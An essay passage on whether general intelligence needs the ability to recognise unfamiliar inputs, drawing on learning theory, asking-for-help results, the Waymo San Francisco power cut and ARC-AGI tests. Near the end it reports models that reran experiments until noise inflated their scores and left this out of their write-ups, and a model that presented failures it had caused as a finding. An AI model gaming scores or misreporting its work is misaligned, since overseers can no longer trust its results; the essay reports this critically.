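It is less clear whether general intelligence requires learning under those conditions. People rely heavily on teachers, books and one another, and Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from generality. A system could keep up with the world because its developers choose what it learns next, in which case the developers, rather than the system, would be recognising what is new.

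## Can an agent act well in unfamiliar situations without recognising them?

Developers can choose what a language model learns next month, but they can't choose each action a car or robot takes when it meets something new. Such an agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The policy supplies an action even when the situation is unfamiliar, just as the cat-and-dog classifier labels an aeroplane. Unlike a wrong label, which can be corrected, a wrong action may do permanent harm. This suggests another argument for the attainment claim: even if an agent can learn without OOD recognition, it needs OOD recognition to act competently in a changing world.

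### Hazards that nobody listed

Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how engineers design safe machines. They list the known hazards (regions of the space of possible situations where harm is likely), put a safety margin around each, and look for the best policy that stays outside the margins. The resulting machine handles the listed hazards well but may fail when it meets any other. Reducing cost and weight makes this worse, because it leaves a design closer to the limits of what works, where a small change in conditions can cause a new kind of failure.

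For an automated car, the new hazard might be an unfamiliar object, such as a one-wheeled electric skateboard, or a change in the car itself, such as a flat tyre. Dietterich also describes a classifier that identified freshwater insects so that biologists could judge the health of streams. It was about 90% accurate on the 54 kinds it had learned, but the United States has about 1,200 species, and samples also contain leaves and rubbish. Dietterich considers the classifier unusable unless it can deal with these other species and debris. In 2011, the error rate for detecting new classes was about 20% when the threshold was set to make false alarms and misses equally common.

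Some hazards are hard to notice because every measurement looks normal. Suppose a car has to stay at least two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The gap never falls below two metres, so the car registers no problem. To recognise the danger, it would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put, which a detector can't do by comparing new inputs with past ones.

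Dietterich concludes that a safe controller has to detect such disturbances and compensate for them, which he says only people currently do. By "controller" he means the whole system, including the car's software, the driver, the engineers who update the software and government regulators. On this account, a machine that can't recognise novelty could still be part of a safe system if people recognised it instead. A machine can also sometimes compensate for a disturbance without recognising it. A car that steers by its distance from the centre of the lane will correct for the pull of a flat tyre without detecting anything unusual, unless the pull is too strong.

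### "Knows what it knows" learning

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) precisely defines a learner that recognises the limits of its knowledge. For each input it receives, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or output "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it then sees the right answer, sometimes with noise. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of times the learner outputs "I don't know" must also stay below a fixed bound. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee doesn't assume that new inputs resemble old ones.

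One of their examples shows why this matters for action. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a finish by one of three paths. Three known numbers describe each stretch of path, and the cost of a stretch is a weighted sum of them. The agent doesn't know that the weights are 1, 2 and 0. It first takes the middle path, which has four stretches described by (1, 1, 1) and one by (1, 0, 0), for a total cost of 4 × 3 + 1 = 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 would also fit these costs exactly. With those weights, the agent would estimate a cost of 14 for each of the other paths and take the middle one forever, even though the top path's true cost is 12.

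A "knows what it knows" learner instead checks which costs its data determine. The bottom path includes a stretch described by (0, 1, 1), which equals (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0). This stretch must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, so the bottom path costs 14 in total. The top path includes stretches described by (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the stretches already travelled can produce. The agent can therefore tell that its data don't determine their cost. It provisionally assumes that they cost nothing, tries the top path and finds that it has the lowest cost.

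Another of their examples shows that a learner's knowledge can cover an unfamiliar input. One customer of a bar always starts a fight unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is there. The learner has to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With three customers (Ann, Ben and Cal), there are six possibilities for who starts fights and who is the peacemaker.

| Starts fights | Keeps the peace | Ann and Ben present | Ann and Cal present | Only Ann present |
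|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben | No fight | Fight | Fight |
| Ann | Cal | Fight | No fight | Fight |
| Ben | Ann | No fight | No fight | No fight |
| Ben | Cal | Fight | No fight | No fight |
| Cal | Ann | No fight | No fight | No fight |
| Cal | Ben | No fight | Fight | No fight |

On the first night, Ann and Ben come. The six possibilities disagree, so the learner outputs "I don't know" and then sees a fight. This leaves the two possibilities in which Cal keeps the peace. On the second night, Ann and Cal come. The learner has never seen this pair, but both remaining possibilities predict no fight, so it can answer with certainty. On the third night, Ann comes alone, and the learner again outputs "I don't know". No fight breaks out, so Ben must be the one who starts them, and the learner can now predict every night correctly. A detector for new combinations of customers would have flagged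 the second night unnecessarily, since the learner could already predict the outcome.

Avoiding every mistake can require a learner to admit ignorance very often, though. Suppose a lamp lights only if certain switches out of 40 are on, and the learner must find out which ones. A learner that guesses "off" whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes. One that must never make a mistake can have to say "I don't know" roughly 2²⁰ times, or about a million. If mistakes do little harm, guessing is clearly better.

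The accuracy guarantee also requires the truth to be among the possibilities that the learner considers. If two customers of the bar could start fights, the learner might rule out all but one of its six possibilities and then be confidently wrong. It can recognise when it doesn't know which of its possibilities is true, but not when all of them are false, as they are in many new situations.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

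Trying an unknown path is sensible if a bad one only makes a single trip worse, but a surgical robot can't learn by trying every possible cut. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of an agent's two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. No strategy can guarantee a good result, however intelligent the agent is. Recognising that the situation is new doesn't help unless the agent can get information from elsewhere.

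In their theory, the information comes from a mentor, who shows the agent what they would do in the current situation. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), considers only whether an agent can avoid catastrophe. At each step, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

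The agent should also become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent cannot do this and still avoid catastrophe. They divide the possible situations into many sections, so that advice about one section doesn't help with the others. An agent that rarely asks has no advice for most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor could have avoided it completely.

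To get a positive result, they need two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The other is local generalisation, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L limits how quickly the mentor's advice loses value as situations get further apart. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.5 apart, following the advice for one in the other raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points.

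Their algorithm gradually learns the mentor's policy, partly by asking for help at random moments. It also asks when it is about to take an action and the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. If the agent makes 100 mistakes and the check keeps the added risk of each below 0.01%, together they add at most about 1%. Without the check, any one of them could be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that a score from an OOD detector could replace the distance.

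The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions determine which situations they meet next. Earlier guarantees often covered only how well an agent did from its current position. By that standard, an agent that had already entered "Hell" counted as successful, because nothing it did there made a difference. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and how often it asks for help can both approach zero, even if it never meets exactly the same situation twice.

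The agent is only as safe as its mentor, and the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. With the settings in the 2024 proof, an agent that planned for T steps would ask its mentor at random on a share T^(−1/(4n+2)) of them, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, this share is 10% when n is 1 and 72% when n is 10, not counting questions about unfamiliar situations.

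These theorems support the attainment claim better than the arguments about learning did. An agent that always asked for help wouldn't need to recognise anything, but it would never become self-sufficient. An agent that asked at random on 1% of steps would miss 99% of the dangerous new situations. Recognition lets the agent ask less often without taking much more risk. However, the theorems show only that combining recognition with asking for help works under certain assumptions. They don't prove that every successful agent must recognise unfamiliar situations, and they have little bearing on environments where mistakes can be repaired.

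### Asking at the right moment

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test it could be anywhere, but the agent ignored it and kept running to the right. It had learned to reach the right-hand wall, which had earned the same reward as reaching the coin during training.

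In the test, the agent could ask for help, and a second program trained on the new levels then chose its action. Trinh and colleagues compared several signals for when to ask, each over 1,000 levels. Five measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action, using quantities such as the highest probability or the highest logit. Asking for help always improved the agent's results, but with these signals the agent rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

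Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector that looked for unusual screens. It did better than the uncertainty signals, especially when it used the agent's internal representation instead of the raw image. But asking for help at random did about as well as the anomaly detector and clearly better than the uncertainty signals, probably because the agent got help early in the level, before it had made its mistake.

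To find out how much could be gained from better timing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than asking at random. The one that received the raw screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the original agent's internal representation. It asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and its requests were concentrated on ledges, where many coins happened to be and a wrong jump would miss them.

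Asking for help at better times therefore improved performance a lot, but it didn't require better detection of novelty. Ledges were common in training, and they were good places to ask because help there changed the outcome. The experiment also suggests that the original agent didn't notice the coin because its internal representation didn't include coins. During training, it could earn every reward without looking at them. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had the same problem with dogs.

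The agent was trained only on this small game, so a more broadly trained agent might well notice the coin. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) turned the problem into a benchmark covering varied environments. In changed conditions, agents have to decide when to hand control to an expert they did not practise with during training.

Agents based on language models have at least some information about their own limits, but they may not use it well. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than a fifth of cases. That figure doesn't come from agents carrying out long tasks, where such errors could accumulate. If an agent had to judge ten times whether it could handle the next step, with an independent 20% chance of error each time, it would get all ten judgements right only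 about 11% of the time. The errors would probably not be independent, however, and the agent could correct some of them.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

In the theory of asking for help, the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act. This assumption failed for a fleet of driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

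Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. On the day of the fire, the cars successfully passed more than 7,000 dark signals, so in most cases they recognised the problem and had a suitable response.

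In a more detailed account to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Cars waiting for a reply stayed where they were, some of them at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reports these stops as more than 1,500 cars. Some of the stops were due to congestion or other drivers rather than dark traffic lights. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually continued by itself.

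The delays still had serious effects, which *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a unit on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Most reports of problems came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

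Stopping to ask for help can be a sensible rule for one car but fail for a fleet. In March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED. Suppose each operator can answer one request a minute (an invented figure). If 60 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If 80 arrive, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour it contains 300 cars, and a car joining it will wait more than four minutes. Stationary cars can also block other cars, which may then need help.

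In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspects that the way companies sort and assign such requests can lengthen delays beyond what the shortage of operators alone would cause. He also points out that clearing a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that other experts at first suspected the power cut had interrupted the phone network and disconnected the cars from their operators. Waymo instead attributes the delays to the backlog of requests.

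If that account is right, the case shows that recognising an unusual situation and asking for help isn't enough when many cars ask at once. Each car noticed a dark traffic light, but none took into account that the lights were out across a large area and that an answer would therefore be slow. The theorems cover how often one agent asks for help. They don't cover how long it waits, or new situations that affect hundreds of agents at once, when help is scarcest.

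Waiting also has consequences. A car that stops at a junction may block an ambulance, whereas a language model that declines a question leaves its user no worse informed. An agent therefore needs a safe way to wait as well as a reason to. Smith writes that a car arguably shouldn't count as fully able to drive itself within its area if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

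The case is weaker evidence that the cars needed to detect novelty better. They already had a workable rule for traffic lights that had lost power, and some of them would have done better to follow it without requesting confirmation. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings told Axios that a power cut in California is "not an edge case", and Waymo's planners could have foreseen one.

Waymo's remedies change how often its cars request help and what the company can detect. According to its filing, a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as having lost power. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars with this information don't need to contact an operator at dark lights. The alert is a crude novelty detector for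 the whole fleet, based on information that no single car has.

These remedies cover power cuts, but other surprises have followed. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept meeting situations they had no set response for. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November several of them caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm. Stopping at a flooded street may well be the right decision for a single car, but Waymo again had to pause the service, so the company, not the cars, still had to respond to the situation as a whole.

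## Could generalisation or answer checking make recognition unnecessary?

Waymo's cars would not have needed to ask for help if they had known what to do at every dark junction and on every flooded street. Perhaps recognising an unfamiliar situation is useful only to a system that handles such situations badly. In that case, developers could improve how the system handles unfamiliar situations instead of making it recognise them, and the attainment claim would be false.

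### Right answers on unfamiliar inputs

A calculator can multiply two seven-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before without detecting that they are new, because its method works for any numbers that fit on the display. If a learned system had equally general methods for most of the tasks people do, an OOD detector would mainly cause false alarms. For example, there is no benefit in flagging a cartoon cat that the cat-and-dog classifier labels correctly.

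How well broad training prepares a model for new tasks is an empirical question, and the answer changed a lot during 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small, hand-designed games. Players get no instructions and must work out what the controls do and how to win. In May 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, published scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both models often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and used their moves to test rules that the game didn't have, much like the familiarity trap in image classifiers. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions although it misunderstood what clicking did, but it never recovered on the second level, which depended on the real rule.

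A few months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's own method, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

A model can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. It is less clear whether Astra did this without recognising that its inputs were unfamiliar. Every game in the test is new, so a model can assume novelty from the start. Astra also wrote down each game's rules in a compact code, and when ARC Prize let it run programs, it wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened next. A mismatch can show a player that a game isn't Breakout, so Astra may have succeeded partly because it noticed what the earlier models had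 missed. The games are also small and predictable, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

Broader training can also make recognition less important, because fewer inputs are unfamiliar. ARC Prize (2025) suspected that models had already trained on puzzles like those in the two earlier versions of its test, which use grids of coloured squares stored as numbers. Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the right colours although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colours, so its training data probably included similar puzzles. A high score on a supposedly new task can therefore come from broad training data as well as from generalisation.

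In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise too poorly for any of this to work. He has argued since the 1990s that they fail on outliers, meaning inputs far from their training examples. One example is a driverless car that crashed into an overturned double trailer. According to the computer scientist Phil Koopman, whom Marcus quotes, the system had not trained on pictures of trailers in that position. A person would have applied a general rule, such as not driving into large objects. Similarly, English speakers can add "-ed" to a verb they have never heard. Marcus concludes that nobody should think AGI is close until the problem of outliers has a general solution.

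Astra's results came after that essay and count against its broadest claim. Astra's method combined a neural network with explicit symbolic rules, which resembles the approach Marcus recommends. In November 2026, Marcus still objected in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that language models are unreliable. He mentioned the argument that they are improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the money invested in them. That doubt is about investment and leaves open how well the models will eventually generalise.

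Even if Marcus is right about neural networks, the remedy he proposes is better generalisation. A car that followed the rule about large objects would avoid the trailer without noticing that it was unusual. Marcus's objection is therefore about whether current methods can generalise this way, and he could agree that doing so would be enough in cases like this one.

A more basic difficulty is that for some inputs, the only right answer is one that admits a limit. The right response to the aeroplane is "neither", and the right response to a question about a made-up disease is that no such disease is known. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from general principles. These answers don't follow from what the system knows, so generalisation can't supply them. A system that responded correctly to all such inputs would already be able to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. Better generalisation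 can make recognition matter less often, but it can't replace it in every case.

### Detecting errors instead of novelty

A user who wants to avoid harm cares whether an answer is wrong, and may not care whether the input was new. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue on these grounds that researchers have been testing safety monitors on the wrong task. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

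D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the right answer for input x. A perfect monitor would reject every input outside this set and accept everything inside it. They call this "out-of-model-scope" detection, and it is the same as error detection.

Guérin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 pictures show how far the two tasks can differ. One network labelled 93.7% of the original test pictures correctly. As the researchers made the pictures brighter, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2% and finally 37.9%. It isn't obvious at which of these steps the pictures become OOD. Suppose a test has 1,000 original pictures and 1,000 at the brightness where accuracy was 55.2%, and a perfect OOD detector rejects all the bright ones. The network makes 63 errors on the originals and 448 on the bright pictures. The detector misses the 63 errors, or 12% of the total, and throws away 552 right answers.

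To see how often this happens, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three collections of familiar pictures with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine showed new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained adversarial examples. They ran two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 tests. Because they knew which pictures were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and measure the share of each network's errors it caught. In the tests with new classes, the median share was below 93%, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse on the altered and adversarial pictures, where it also rejected many correct answers.

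They then compared six real monitors across the 54 tests, and the results depended on whether they counted unfamiliar pictures or errors. A monitor called Outside-the-Box accepts an input only if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the features of the training data. It was clearly the most cautious of the six when judged on errors, but not on novelty. A researcher who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore choose the wrong one.

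Familiar data can make a monitor worse. One of the networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats those 127 as safe. When Guérin and colleagues left out the training pictures that the network had mislabelled, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were correct either way.

These results are a good reason to judge a classifier's monitor by how well it detects errors, but weaker evidence that novelty doesn't matter. On new classes every answer is wrong, and the perfect OOD detector did catch most of the errors in those tests. A perfect error detector isn't available, because it would need the right answers. Real error detectors learn from examples and can fail on new kinds of input. After practising only on trivia, Kadavath and colleagues' model could predict its own success much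 better on trivia than on Python programming. Anyone relying on such a detector still needs to know whether it works in the present situation, which depends on whether that situation is unlike those it learned from. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including unfamiliar inputs in tests of error detection.

Engineers working on camera-based aircraft landing have taken up the distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts Guérin and colleagues' definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses almost the same term for a different test, which checks whether the network's internal activity contains the features that its answers normally rely on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the answer, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence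 is high.

That test comes close to the ability that matters for general intelligence, which is telling when training provides a poor basis for a response. Whether a picture passes depends on whether the usual evidence is present, regardless of how strange or ordinary the picture is. The test would probably still miss cases where the usual features are present but misleading, such as an unfamiliar machine standing next to a dog.

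### Checking answers from outside

A system may not need to be able to judge its own answers if something else can check them. The clearest case is mathematics. In the language Lean, people or models can write proofs that a small program checks step by step against fixed rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on how confident the author was or how unfamiliar the problem is. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a proof has a 5% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the model can't tell which are right. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the checker will find it.

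The same idea works for some other tasks. In a refinement loop, a program proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and revises it. For a puzzle, the feedback can come from worked examples that the solution should reproduce. ARC Prize verified a loop that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of its test, from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize also cites Steve Hsu, who used such a loop to produce a new result in quantum physics, so the method isn't limited to problems with known solutions. It concluded that AI could reliably automate tasks if the model contained enough knowledge of the field and the task provided verifiable feedback, but noted that building such checks is expensive.

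A checker can replace self-knowledge only where someone can say exactly what counts as a right answer. Lean can't check whether a formal theorem expresses what the mathematician meant, for instance. Where the check is a noisy score, a model can also exploit the noise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training language models. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved in a paper the models had not seen. Sol reached at best 15% of it after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

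Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts showed that both models recognised this would inflate their results, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye report that researchers had to check every result. The models had some knowledge of their own failure here but did not pass it on, so a better detector inside the model would not have been enough.

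Most office work has no automatic checker. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models some of its own tasks, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A careful researcher would probably have suspected the setup when so many runs returned no answer.

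A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

Some of the models' faults have little to do with recognising limits. In October, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, which may only show poor taste. Astra's misreading of the empty runs is more relevant, because a model might make that mistake if it can't tell a failed experiment from a finding, or if it can tell but doesn't act on it. One example isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

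When people check a system's results, their time is limited, so it helps if the system can flag the results most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model produces 100 results, 20 of them wrong, and a researcher has time to check 20. A random selection would catch about four errors, but if 15 of the errors were among the 20 results the model rated least certain, checking those would catch 15. Some checks also come too late, since a surgeon can't undo a cut. An outside check can therefore fully replace a system's ability to judge its own reliability where checking is quick, reliable and possible before any harm occurs, but in much of what people do at least one of these conditions fails.

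### An ideal agent without a detector

AIXI, the ideal learner in Legg and Hutter's theory, manages without a novelty detector. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a starting weight, which is larger for simpler environments. After each observation x, it changes the weight w of each hypothesis ν by Bayes' rule:

new w(ν) = w(ν) × ν(x) / Σ_μ w(μ) × μ(x)

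where ν(x) is the probability that ν gave to x. Hypotheses that predicted the observation gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose a robot that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule puts 99% of its belief in "the locks are the same as yesterday" and 1% in "someone has changed the locks". Its key then fails to open a door. The probability of this is 0.1% under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second. Multiplying each hypothesis's share of belief by these probabilities gives 0.00099 and 0.005, so the second hypothesis now has 0.005/0.00599, or 83%, of the belief. If the key fails in a second door, that rises above 99.9%. The robot will then plan as if it had noticed the change, although no separate step detected it.

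This is a good argument against requiring a separate detector, but not against requiring the ability to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. The sum in the update, 0.00599, is the probability that the robot assigned to what it saw. The robot computes this novelty score anyway, and its shift in belief is a response to the score. AIXI therefore seems to recognise such inputs without a dedicated component.

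The method fails when the truth isn't among the hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent assumes it lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, so the agent is almost certain that the coin lands heads 90% of the time. More tosses won't help, because the agent can only shift its belief between two wrong hypotheses. The "knows what it knows" learner in the previous section had the same weakness.

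The agent could detect the problem with a further check that measures surprise, which is −log₂ p bits for an observation with probability p. If the coin really landed heads 90% of the time, the surprise under that hypothesis would average 0.47 bits per toss, but over these 100 tosses it averages 1.58. The agent has to make this comparison separately because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another and doesn't test whether the best of them fits the data well. Alternatively, the agent could include a catch-all hypothesis that gives heads and tails equal chances. Even with a starting weight of one in a million, that hypothesis would have nearly all the belief after the 100 tosses. But a catch-all that wins whenever every specific hypothesis fails is a kind of novelty detector.

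AIXI avoids most of this trouble because it considers every computable environment, but nobody can build it because no program can calculate its predictions exactly. A real agent is much smaller than the world it lives in and can consider only a small part of what might be true. Like the agent with the coin, it will often need to do more than update among its hypotheses. In the ideal case, then, recognition can be built into ordinary learning, but a real system probably needs something more.

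### What a proof of necessity would look like

None of these arguments proves that recognition is necessary or unnecessary, but there is a proof that a different ability is necessary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They assume only that the agent performs well, and nothing about how it works inside. They then show that anyone who could observe the agent's choices could reconstruct the model from them.

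In their setting, an environment has a finite number of states, and P is the probability that a given action in one state leads to a particular next state. Goals are sequences of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of reaching any of them must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

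|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might be for a lever to open a gate at most 30 times in 100 pulls, and the other for it to do so more than 30 times. A competent agent will pursue the more likely goal. Raising the threshold from 30 will eventually make the agent switch goals, and the switching point shows roughly how often the lever works. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound on the error is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps.

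Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

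In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, finding the engineer is the better choice. To choose well across many such tasks, the robot must have learned how likely each step of the repair is to succeed, which is a form of knowledge about its own abilities.

But the robot knows the building and the machine. The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, which excludes new rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent mistakes such as choosing "Hell" in Plaut and colleagues' example. Recognising an unfamiliar situation matters most when the rules are new or a mistake would be permanent. The theorem also requires little knowledge of rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound for goals of 51 steps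 is about 0.007, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's behaviour may not show whether the event can happen at all.

The reconstructed model also contains no information about where it stops being reliable. Richens and colleagues say they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They discuss an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that does cover changing environments. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned what causes what. But an agent could have this knowledge about the world without being able to tell when a change lies outside the set.

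A similar proof for recognition would probably have to start from choices between acting and taking a safe option. In every situation, the agent could either act, for a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, or fetch an engineer for a guaranteed reward t. If its chance of success is p, it should act when p is greater than t. An agent that acts when t is 0.6 but fetches the engineer when t is 0.7 is treating p as somewhere between the two. If it chose well at every value of t, even in unfamiliar situations, its behaviour would have to contain a good estimate of its own reliability there.

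Such a proof would be fairly easy mathematically, but its assumption would be disputed. No agent can choose well in every unfamiliar situation, for the same reason that no detector can recognise every kind of novelty, so the proof would need a restricted set of situations. A critic could also reply that an agent might be generally competent without facing such choices, because it has no engineer to call or because someone else decides when to call one. Richens and colleagues found a similar exception to their own result. An agent that pursues only the immediate effects of its next action can choose perfectly without learning a world model, so a model is necessary only when goals take several steps. Recognition may likewise be unnecessary for a system that answers single questions for people who check the answers, and much harder to avoid for one that carries out long tasks alone.
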